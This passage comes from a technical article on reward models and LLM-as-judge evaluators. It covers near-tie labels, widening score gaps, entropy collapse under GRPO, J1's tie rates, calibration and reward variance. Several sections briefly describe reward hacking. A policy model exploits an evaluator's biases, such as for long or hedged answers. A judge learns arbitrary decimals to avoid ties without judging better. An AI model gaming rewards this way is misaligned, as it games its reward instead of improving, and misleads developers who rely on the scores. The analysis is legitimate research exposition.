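They also tested whether labels are less consistent when the gap between two responses' scores is small. They had GPT-4 compare 512 pairs of responses 12 times each, and sorted the pairs by the gap between their reward model scores. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and for more than 50% in the fifth with the largest. The difference is fairly modest, and repeated answers from one judge measure its own uncertainty, not disagreement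 between people.

Lin and colleagues recommend dropping pairs with small gaps, and report that their reward models improved despite the smaller dataset. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping near-ties but labelling them more precisely. It notes that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose between four levels of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". Meta then merged the top two levels for training and discarded the rest.

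Liu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie or 0.75 for "slightly better". The loss keeps the same form, with this number in place of p, so a tie pulls the gap towards zero and "slightly better" pulls it towards 1.10. If the labels are right on average, a finer scale doesn't change what the model should learn, but it makes each label less noisy. In their experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and new kinds of data. Including some tied pairs also helped, even when the total number of pairs stayed the same.

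The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A near-tie can mislead the reward model if the label has to pick a winner, but the same pair is useful training data if it is labelled 0.5, meaning a tie.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. If annotators instead use it for a small improvement that everyone would notice, the share who would prefer the response is close to 100%, and a label of 0.75 compresses the difference.

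### When training widens the gaps

Training can also push scores apart. When each pair has only one label, the probability p that the chosen response is preferred is effectively 1, and the score gap that matches p, ln(p / (1 − p)), has no upper limit. A gap of 3 leaves a loss of 0.049 and a gap of 6 leaves 0.002, so widening the gap always lowers the loss at least slightly. A large network may be able to fit every label in its training data, including those for pairs that would split a larger group of raters 60–40. If it does, its score gaps on those pairs keep growing with further training.

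Hong and colleagues traced this inside the network. A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into a score. During training, the final layer's weights stayed about the same size, but the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved further apart, and the distances between them became more uneven.

To test the effect on accuracy, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of responses written by 17 language models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the correct answers. On new prompts answered by the same 17 models, the rankings from one standard Bradley–Terry reward model had a Kendall's τ of 0.705 with ArmoRM's. When four other models wrote the responses, τ fell to 0.587.

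A change of writing style could explain that fall even if training had not widened the gaps between scores too far, so the comparison of training rules is more informative. A rule that pushed scores apart even harder was consistently less accurate than the standard one. A rule that stopped rewarding gaps beyond a fixed size sometimes did better. A rule that removed the influence of score size altogether did worse in every test, which suggests that the size of a gap carries some useful information.

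Their own remedy adds a penalty when the average score in a training batch moves away from zero. This doesn't limit gaps directly, since scores of +5 and −5 also average zero, but in practice it made the size of the hidden states much more even. They then tried it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a benchmark called RM-Bench:

| Pairs in RM-Bench | Standard training | With the strongest penalty |
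|---|---|---|
| Hard (subtle differences) | 47.8% | 55.7% |
| Normal | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Easy | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| Overall | 70.1% | 70.0% |

The standard model was slightly worse than guessing on the hard pairs. The penalty made it better at subtle differences and worse at obvious ones, with no overall gain. Even so, a policy model trained with the penalised reward model wrote responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

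### Different scores for equally good responses

Wide score gaps are a fault when the answers are equally good. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 18 means only about one rater in 66 million would prefer Farah's name to Djokovic's.

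Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties, with a tolerance ε below which a gap counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

Most benchmarks test only discriminative ability, because they assume that one response is always better. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% on the Wimbledon question.

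Their theory assumes that quality comes in separate levels, such as right and wrong, and that a score is the level plus some noise. If the noise never exceeds half the distance between levels, a better response always outscores a worse one. But two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. With ε measured as a fraction of the distance between neighbouring levels:

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

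specificity = ε(2 − ε)

Raising the tolerance improves specificity but reduces discriminative ability. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when the tolerance ε is 2/3. Replacing the raw scores with two values, with the cutoff halfway between right and wrong, raises both measures to 100%.

The perfect result depends on the noise being limited. With normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is half the distance between levels, raw scores put 92% of unequal pairs in the right order. Two-valued scores order only 71% correctly, and most of the rest become ties. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that rounding still improves the average of specificity and discriminative ability, but that average gives the two equal weight. If quality varied continuously, with no equally good responses, rounding could not improve specificity and could only lose information.

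In practice, nobody knows where the levels lie, so their method estimates which scores are too close to separate:

1. It runs the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.
2. It uses the variation between runs to estimate how uncertain each score is.
3. For each pair of responses, it calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount, which was 10 points for Skywork.
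4. It groups responses so that this probability is high for every pair within a group (above 80% for Skywork).
5. It ranks the groups by average score and gives every response in a group the same whole-number reward.

The researchers chose the cut-offs using just 13 handwritten prompts. They then tested four reward models on questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark that have several correct answers.

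| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → grouped | Specificity, raw → grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

Grouping looks more harmful on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. Grouping lowered this accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM.

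Training results support accepting this drawback. In one experiment, 80% of a reward model's training pairs favoured the response that followed instructions correctly. The other 20% favoured whichever of two equally correct responses used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and eventually got worse at following instructions. By the end, it scattered "possibly" through its answer to a riddle. A policy model trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed as good at following instructions.

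A second experiment trained policy models with GRPO on all four ordinary reward models. Grouped scores did better in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. The standard for a clear difference was low, at one standard deviation across three runs. In one of those 14, the average score on a mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs failed badly. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Grouping added 15% to training time.

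Earlier work had found that rewards with too little variance slow training. Viswanathan and colleagues add that variance helps only when it comes from real differences in quality.

### When a small gap is correct

Compression is a fault when raters would reliably prefer one of two responses but the reward model gives them nearly equal scores. If the responses are equally good, nearly equal scores are correct.

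To find out which is the case, a developer could take pairs with very small score gaps and have several raters compare each pair more than once. If nearly all the raters choose the same response, the responses differ in a way that the reward model's scores barely reflect, and grouping the scores would remove even that small gap.

If individual raters keep changing their minds about which of two responses is better, there is probably no difference worth reporting. If each rater is consistent but the raters split evenly, a zero gap between the two scores correctly predicts an even vote but hides a real dispute. More labels of the same kind would leave the gap at zero, because a single score per response can't show that people disagree.

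## What reinforcement learning does to a judge's scores

A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. A judge writes out some reasoning before its score, so it can reason differently about the same response a second time and give it a different score. Reinforcement learning makes some of these outputs more likely and others less likely. It can therefore change how consistently a judge scores one response, how widely its scores spread across many responses, or both.

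### One round of training

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges with GRPO, starting from ordinary Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Of the 22,000 training pairs, 17,000 came from everyday requests and 5,000 from mathematics problems. For the judge that scores one response at a time, a round goes like this:

1. The judge reads a request and one response, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. It does this five times. It also scores the other response in the pair, without seeing the two together.
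2. The training program compares the scores of the two responses. The reward is 1 if the better response has the higher score and 0 otherwise.
3. The program converts the rewards into advantages with the GRPO formula.
4. It updates the judge so that reasoning and scores with a positive advantage become more likely.

Suppose the five pairs of scores, with the better response first, are 8 and 7, 7 and 7, 8 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 6. The first, third and fifth pairs get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The mean reward is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.82 for the three correct rankings and −1.22 for the tie and the wrong ranking. The judge becomes less likely to repeat the reasoning behind those two.

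Whitehouse and colleagues don't state the reward for a tie, but it is presumably 0, the same as for a wrong ranking, because equal scores don't put the better response first. When a judge can't tell which response is better, equal scores would always get a reward of 0, while two different scores chosen at random would get 1 half the time. Training can therefore teach a judge to avoid ties, for instance by adding arbitrary decimals to its scores, even if it gets no better at recognising quality.

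This reward doesn't favour high scores, because adding a point to both responses' scores leaves their ranking unchanged. A judge could also earn the full reward with only two scores, by giving the better response in every pair a 9 and the worse one a 3.

### Why verdicts on the same item become more certain

The effect on verdict entropy is easiest to see when a judge chooses between two responses, A and B. Suppose A is right and the judge picks it 70% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7, so the advantage (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) is +0.3 for A and −0.7 for B.

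A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible output and converts the logits into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how one training step changes these logits in a simplified model that has a separate parameter for each choice:

change in logit = learning rate × probability × advantage

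With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible, A's logit rises by 0.21 and B's falls by 0.21. The probability of A rises from 70% to 78%, and verdict entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.76 bits.

If B is the right answer instead, the same step lowers the probability of A to 61%, and verdict entropy rises to 0.97 bits. But with further training, the probability of A drops below 50% and continues towards zero, so entropy eventually falls in this case too.

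Cui and colleagues give the general rule as an approximation:

change in entropy ≈ −learning rate × covariance of (log probability, probability × advantage)

The covariance is positive when the choices a model already makes most often also have the highest advantages. This is the case on most items for a judge that is usually right, so training mainly raises the probability of the verdicts it was already most likely to give.

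In their experiments, Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and coding problems. Entropy fell quickly towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, along with 76% of the improvement in accuracy. They fitted the relationship with a simple curve:

accuracy = b − a × e^entropy

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy cannot rise above b − a.

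None of these models was a judge. The researchers measured uncertainty about each next token (a word or part of a word) and averaged it over whole answers, which consist mostly of reasoning. The theory applies to any choice, including a judge's verdict, but the figures don't show how fast the entropy of that verdict would fall.

### Entropy collapse is common but avoidable

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change is distorted because it treats different states of the model's output as equivalent. Cui and colleagues themselves note that studies with other models or training data found different patterns.

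The best evidence that models don't trade entropy for accuracy at a fixed rate comes from Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model while holding its entropy near the starting level. Its accuracy on a competition exam kept rising and ended higher than when the same model was trained without this control.

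They also found that loosening GRPO's limit on probability increases could prevent the collapse. GRPO normally limits, or "clips", how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. With the looser limit, unlikely tokens with positive advantages could gain more probability, and entropy rose during training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that suitable clipping can prevent collapse on its own.

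Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean poor results either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy close to zero early on, yet the model solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. In one run with Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues had designed to preserve entropy, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

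In a preliminary experiment for J1, Whitehouse and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the training of their 8-billion-parameter judge. The judge's output became longer and more repetitive, and its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.1% on RewardBench and from 48.3% to 42.4% on a test of detailed instructions. The bonus applied to everything the judge wrote, so it may have mostly encouraged rambling.

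The reward determines how much variation training must remove. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding only correct answers drives a model to put all its probability on a single correct response. The reward doesn't strictly require this, because any mixture of correct responses earns just as much.

A judge that names the better response must become certain of its verdict to earn the full reward every time, but its reasoning can still vary. J1's scores can vary too, because the reward penalises variation only when it changes the ranking. A judge that always scores the better response between 7 and 9 and the worse one between 3 and 5 never gets the order wrong.

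### Certain about each item, spread across items

Readers can confuse low verdict entropy with low score entropy when a report uses only the word "entropy". Three invented judges show the difference. Each judge scores the same large set of responses several times, and the responses are spread evenly over ten levels of quality.

| How the judge scores | Verdict entropy | Score entropy |
|---|---|---|
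| Gives every response an 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives each level of quality its own score, the same every time | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Picks a score from 1 to 10 at random each time | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

The first two judges are equally certain, but a reader can learn everything about quality from the second judge's verdicts and nothing from the first's. A judge that moves from the third row towards the second loses verdict entropy and becomes more useful, but compression moves a judge towards the first row instead.

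A badly built test can miss a judge like the one in the first row. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct candidate first when judges chose between two, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfect. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the test.

The new version has a judge evaluate each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. This separates the effect of wording from the variation that occurs when a judge repeats an evaluation under the same instructions. Changing the wording had the largest effect when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, about three times the next largest. A judge can therefore be consistent under identical instructions and still give a different score when they are reworded.

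*JudgeSense* tests finished models, so it can't show how reinforcement learning changed them. The entropy studies above follow mathematics and coding models, not judges. Whitehouse and colleagues plot J1's rewards and output length during training, but not its score entropy. The closest evidence they give is the tie rate before and after training.

### J1's ties before and after training

The 8-billion-parameter judge that scores one response at a time gave both responses the same score in far fewer pairs after training. Whitehouse and colleagues tested it on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with known solutions, and on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs.

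Interpreting the accuracy figures requires knowing how they treat ties. If a tie earned half a mark, the untrained judge would have been right on only 41% of the PPE Correctness pairs that it did separate, and 45% on JudgeBench. Both are worse than guessing, so ties almost certainly count as misses. That makes it possible to work out the wrong rankings and the accuracy on untied pairs:

| | PPE Correctness, before → after | JudgeBench, before → after |
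|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 42.9% → 53.8% | 46.3% → 57.7% |
| Wrong ranking | 32.0% → 36.8% | 26.8% → 34.3% |
| Tie | 25.1% → 9.4% | 26.9% → 8.0% |
| Correct when not tied | 57.3% → 59.4% | 63.3% → 62.7% |

The trained judge gives different scores to the two responses in many more pairs, but when it does, it is hardly more often right than before. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from having fewer ties. Breaking the ties that training removed at random would have brought accuracy to 50.8% on PPE Correctness and 55.8% on JudgeBench.

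The actual results were 3 points higher on PPE Correctness and 2 points higher on JudgeBench. PPE Correctness has so many pairs that a 3-point difference is too large to be luck, so the judge did learn something about quality. The difference on JudgeBench is only about seven pairs.

These results count against a simple story in which reinforcement learning makes a judge give everything the same score. They also show why a lower tie rate is weak evidence of better judgement. The trained 70-billion-parameter judge tied more often than the trained 8-billion-parameter one, on 13.7% and 16.6% of pairs, but it was right on 75% and 72% of the pairs it separated. (Whitehouse and colleagues give no tie rate for the larger model before training.)

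Another version of J1, which reads both responses together and scores each one, does cluster its scores on a few values, with wide gaps between the better and worse responses. The version that sees one response at a time uses more of the range and leaves smaller gaps. Both learned from the same pairs by the same method, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine how much a judge compresses its scores.

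Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to comparing two responses directly, which makes them easier to tell apart. Clustering is harmless if a developer only needs to know which of the two is better, but it matters more if the scores are used to rank many responses, because several good ones may all get the same high score.

Judges that compare two responses can also change their verdict when the order of the responses is swapped. Verdict entropy doesn't detect this, because a judge can give the same verdict every time it sees A first and the opposite verdict every time it sees B first. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in PPE Correctness, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs. Training on both orders reduced this to 36.8%, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced it to 28.7%.

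### Written reasoning also narrows the range of verdicts

J1's certainty comes partly from reinforcement learning and partly from writing out its reasoning. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the effect of reasoning in judges they did not train.

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. It might give 7 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 40% and 6 a probability of 10%. The usual method takes the most likely score, 7, and ignores the rest. The mean, 7.3, keeps more of the information, so it can distinguish between two responses that both get a 7.

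Wang and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to judge pairs of responses, with and without writing an explanation first. Writing an explanation narrowed the range of verdicts in every comparison they report. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time from 1 to 9, explanations reduced the average standard deviation of its possible scores from 0.8 points to 0.3. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

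The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, tasks and formats. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored one response at a time. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Most likely score, with → without reasoning | Mean score, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% |
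| Mistral 7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% |

Leaving out the reasoning improved results by an average of 6.5 points when the judge's score was the mean over its probabilities, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most likely score. Without reasoning, the probabilities hold more information, but a method that uses only the most likely score misses it.

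Ties hid much of that information. When the judges scored without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. The mean score was higher for the better response in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. Giving the judges 99 possible scores instead of nine reduced Llama's ties to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly to 20%.

Wang and colleagues also tried lowering a response's score when the judge was unsure about it, by subtracting a measure of how far the score might fall below the mean. This improved results on RewardBench by less than a point for both GPT-4o and Llama.

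Reasoning usually helped the smaller models, however, when the judges only had to name the better of two responses. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 on the MT-Bench test fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. A small model apparently needs to work through such a comparison, and the benefit of doing so outweighs the loss of detail in its probabilities.

The narrowing also reflects only part of a judge's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of scores after one explanation, which the judge produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. If the judge concludes in that explanation that a response is weak, little doubt remains about the score. But it might have reached a different conclusion in another explanation.

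In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues had their trained judges score each response 32 times, with fresh reasoning each time, and averaged the scores. Accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 53.8% to 60.7% for the smaller judge and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the larger one. Breaking the larger judge's ties at random would have raised its accuracy to only about 72%.

These judges' scores still varied after training, and the variation carried information about which response was better. If training had reduced the judges' verdict entropy to zero, all 32 scores would have been identical and averaging them would have changed nothing.

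### Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

A judge's certainty is useful only if it matches the judge's accuracy. A judge that is 95% sure should be right about 95% of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning causes a mismatch between certainty and accuracy is stronger for models that solve problems than for judges.

Ma and colleagues tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training on mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the values bunched near the top. On a competition exam, a measure of how far its confidence exceeded its accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

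Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities their mathematics model gave to both correct and incorrect answers, and narrowed the gap between them. This makes the model's confidence less useful for telling good answers from bad. The problem was worse when they encouraged entropy collapse and less severe when they rewarded entropy.

Ma and colleagues explain why overconfidence is hard to fix with a single reward. When a model is already overconfident, the update that most improves its accuracy tends to raise its confidence further, while better calibration requires lowering its confidence. They therefore have the model state its confidence after its answer, and they reward the two parts separately. This method matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

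In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to compare JudgeBench responses and state their confidence. Most were overconfident. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, with an average gap of 39 percentage points between its confidence and accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, did much better on both measures. The tested version was right 77% of the time, with an average gap of 12 points, although its accuracy also fell short of its stated confidence when that confidence was highest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since the models differ in many other ways, but it doesn't support the idea that such training necessarily makes a judge more overconfident than others.

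A model that checks its own answers falls between the two groups. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked models whether the answer they had just given was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as a confidence score. For multiple-choice tasks, the score was the probability of the chosen option.

They further trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning, using different methods on the same tasks. They say in the abstract that GRPO made confidence less reliable, but their results show little change. The chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 80.6% to 80.9%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.163 to 0.135.

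Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct examples, worked much better, raising the first figure to 87.9% and cutting the second to 0.034. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more GRPO didn't fix its confidence, but not that GRPO caused the problem.

The original model's confidence scores on trivia questions were bunched at both ends of the scale. Xie and colleagues had the model look up information whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so fewer than 6% of the scores lay in between. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased that share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

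The original model was thus nearly certain about almost every answer, which kept its verdict entropy low, but it sorted the answers into two large groups, so its score entropy was not low. The groups were informative, since a correct trivia answer got higher confidence than a wrong one 83% of the time. But the model had no middle range of scores to show which answers were doubtful.

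## What happens when bunched scores train another model

A policy model learns from differences between the scores of its responses, so it learns slowly when an evaluator gives those responses nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds even if the evaluator ranks every pair of responses correctly.

### Reward variance

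Their measure is reward variance, which describes how widely an evaluator's scores spread across the responses that a policy model would write to one prompt:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

Reward variance gives more weight to responses that the policy model is more likely to write. A large gap between two responses' scores adds almost nothing if the policy model hardly ever writes one of them. The same evaluator can therefore produce high reward variance with one policy model and low variance with another.

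Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average quality of responses by a given amount grows at least in proportion to:

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The reward variance here is the average over all training prompts at the start of training. If this average is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. A high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the formula gives only a minimum.

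The proof is easiest to follow in the simplified model from the previous section, where a training step changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The advantage here is the score minus the mean score. If every likely response scores close to the mean, all these changes are near zero and a training step barely affects the policy model. Razin and colleagues show that a low reward variance also limits how fast the changes can grow during training, so the policy model and the true quality of its responses stay close to where they started for a long time.

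An invented example shows how little accuracy helps. A policy model is equally likely to write any of four responses, and two evaluators score them:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, from worst response to best | 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| First change in the best response's logit (learning rate of 1) | +0.0004 | +0.17 |

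Evaluator B gets half the pairs wrong, yet it promotes the best response 450 times as fast.

The theorem covers training on the scores themselves. It doesn't cover GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges errors along with small gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by a constant isn't an easy fix either, because training estimates each update from a few sampled responses, and multiplication enlarges the sampling error along with the signal. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying the scores didn't change the overall pattern.

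### Experiments with less accurate evaluators

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated the reward model ArmoRM's scores as true quality. They trained five other reward models to imitate its preferences, each on a different mixture of responses from the policy model and from other models. They also made a copy of ArmoRM that ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between scores. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they used each evaluator to train a policy model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table leaves out two of the five mixtures.

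| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy model's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

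Training with the compressed copy improved true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Even the original ArmoRM, whose scores defined true quality in this experiment, produced less improvement than one of the models that imitated it for the first couple of passes through the training prompts.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy had a correlation of −0.40. An average of the two measures had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of evaluators. Among the five imitators, reward variance also rose with accuracy on the policy model's own responses, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The compressed copy is better evidence, because poor accuracy can't explain why the policy model improved slowly when trained with it.

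The advantage of a less accurate evaluator may not last. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imitators and could fall. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest reward variance produced the largest gains in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and those gains didn't carry over to true quality.

Small gaps between scores matter less outside training. If a developer only wants to pick the best of several finished responses, an evaluator that ranks them perfectly is always the best choice, however close its scores are.

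### A judge that gives every response the same score

If a judge gives every response in a group the same score, GRPO gets no training signal from that score and can train only on the other parts of the reward, if there are any.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, work out such a case. They trained a "planner" model to write plans for solving programming problems. A second model, which stayed fixed, read each plan and wrote the code. The planner's reward was:

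reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × plan score × uplift

Success is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The plan score, from 0 to 1, comes from an evaluator that reads the plan. Uplift is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate, compared with giving it no plan.

Let q be the success rate with a particular plan and q₀ the rate with no plan. If the evaluator gives every plan the same score c, the average reward is:

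0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5c × q₀

For any one problem, q₀ is the same for every plan, so the evaluator only multiplies the success rates by a positive number and adds a constant. Neither step affects GRPO's comparisons, so the planner learns to prefer the same plans as it would if success were the only reward.

Han and colleagues came close to this case in practice when they used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the evaluator. Despite detailed scoring instructions, it gave the top score to 573 of 600 plans (95.5%), so at least 91% of all pairs of plans tied. They compared it with an evaluator they had trained on good plans and copies of those plans with deliberately inserted flaws.

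| Reward used to train the planner | Average result on four coding tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Success only | 52.3% |
| Success, plus ordinary judge's score × uplift | 51.5% |
| Success, plus trained evaluator's score × uplift | 54.9% |
| Success, plus trained evaluator's score without uplift | 51.6% |

Adding the ordinary judge should have made no difference, but the result was 0.7 points lower than with training on success alone. A gap that small could be due to chance, or the few plans that scored below the maximum may have misled the planner.

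The trained evaluator separated plans much better. In a test on mathematics problems, it gave good solutions an average of 0.93 and flawed copies 0.27. But when the researchers added its score directly, without multiplying it by uplift, the planner did no better than with success alone (last row of the table). They suggest that a plan can be clear and sensible but still leave out a detail that the second model needs.

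### Why scores bunch as training proceeds

An evaluator's scores can be well spread at the start of training and bunch later, even if the evaluator never changes. One cause is that the policy model improves. Suppose a judge's scale stops at 9, and that without this limit its scores for the model's responses would average 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 2% of responses would then reach the maximum. If training raised the average to 9, half would reach it, and at an average of 10.5, 84% would.

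Responses also become more alike, because reinforcement learning often lowers the entropy of a policy model's output, as the studies in the previous section found. A group of 16 responses may then contain 16 versions of the same answer, which lowers the evaluator's reliability. If the standard deviation of true quality falls from 1 to 0.25 while that of the evaluator's error stays at 0.5, reliability drops from 0.8 to 0.2.

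Reliability also affects what the policy model learns. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores one point above its group is better by 0.8 points on average at the start, but by only 0.2 points later. The rest of its lead is error. Random errors cancel out over many updates, but the policy model can learn to exploit consistent ones, such as a preference for long answers. Once nearly all its responses have the features the evaluator overrates, their scores bunch near the top whether or not the responses are good.

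### Rubric failures in virtual try-on

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe an evaluator whose scores improved and then got worse. They used GRPO to train an image model for virtual try-on, which produces a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. In one version of the training, GPT-5-mini wrote a list of pass-or-fail items for each person and garment, then checked the generated images against it. The share of items that images failed changed as follows:

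| Stage of training | Items failed |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40, when the reward peaked | 3% |
| Around step 60 | 15% |
| End of training | 19% |

At the peak, the rubric did little to distinguish better images from worse ones. The variance of a pass-or-fail item is p(1 − p), where p is the share that fail, and it fell from 0.098 at the start to 0.029 at the peak. Many items never separated the images. In one rubric the researchers examined, 19 of the 37 items were general checks for faults such as blurring or duplicated limbs, and every image passed them.

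Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts at different times on images of similar quality. In a separate check of test images by the stronger GPT-5, the weighted count of errors fell from 6.02 before training to 5.06 at step 40, then rose to 5.60 at step 60. This suggests that the images themselves improved and then became somewhat worse, so the judge's inconsistency is only part of the explanation.

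But a change in quality doesn't explain everything either. At step 60 the error count was still lower than before training, but the share of failed items was higher than at the start. The judge may have become stricter, or the later rubrics and garments may have been harder. The researchers could have checked by saving some early images and having the judge rescore them at each stage with the same rubric.

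Another version of the training shows how a narrow spread can hold back one aspect of quality. The judge scored five aspects of each image from 0 to 1, and the reward was the average of the five scores. Scores for keeping the person and background unchanged had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07 within a group, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for fitting the garment correctly. An aspect with a narrow spread has little influence on which image has the best average. At the peak, scores for the person and background had risen by 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the garment. But the person and background scores had started at 0.92, so they had less room to improve.

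### Comparing the training judge with a stronger judge

A second evaluator that takes no part in training can help show whether rising scores reflect better responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as this evaluator in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then used these judges to train policy models for up to 1,200 steps.

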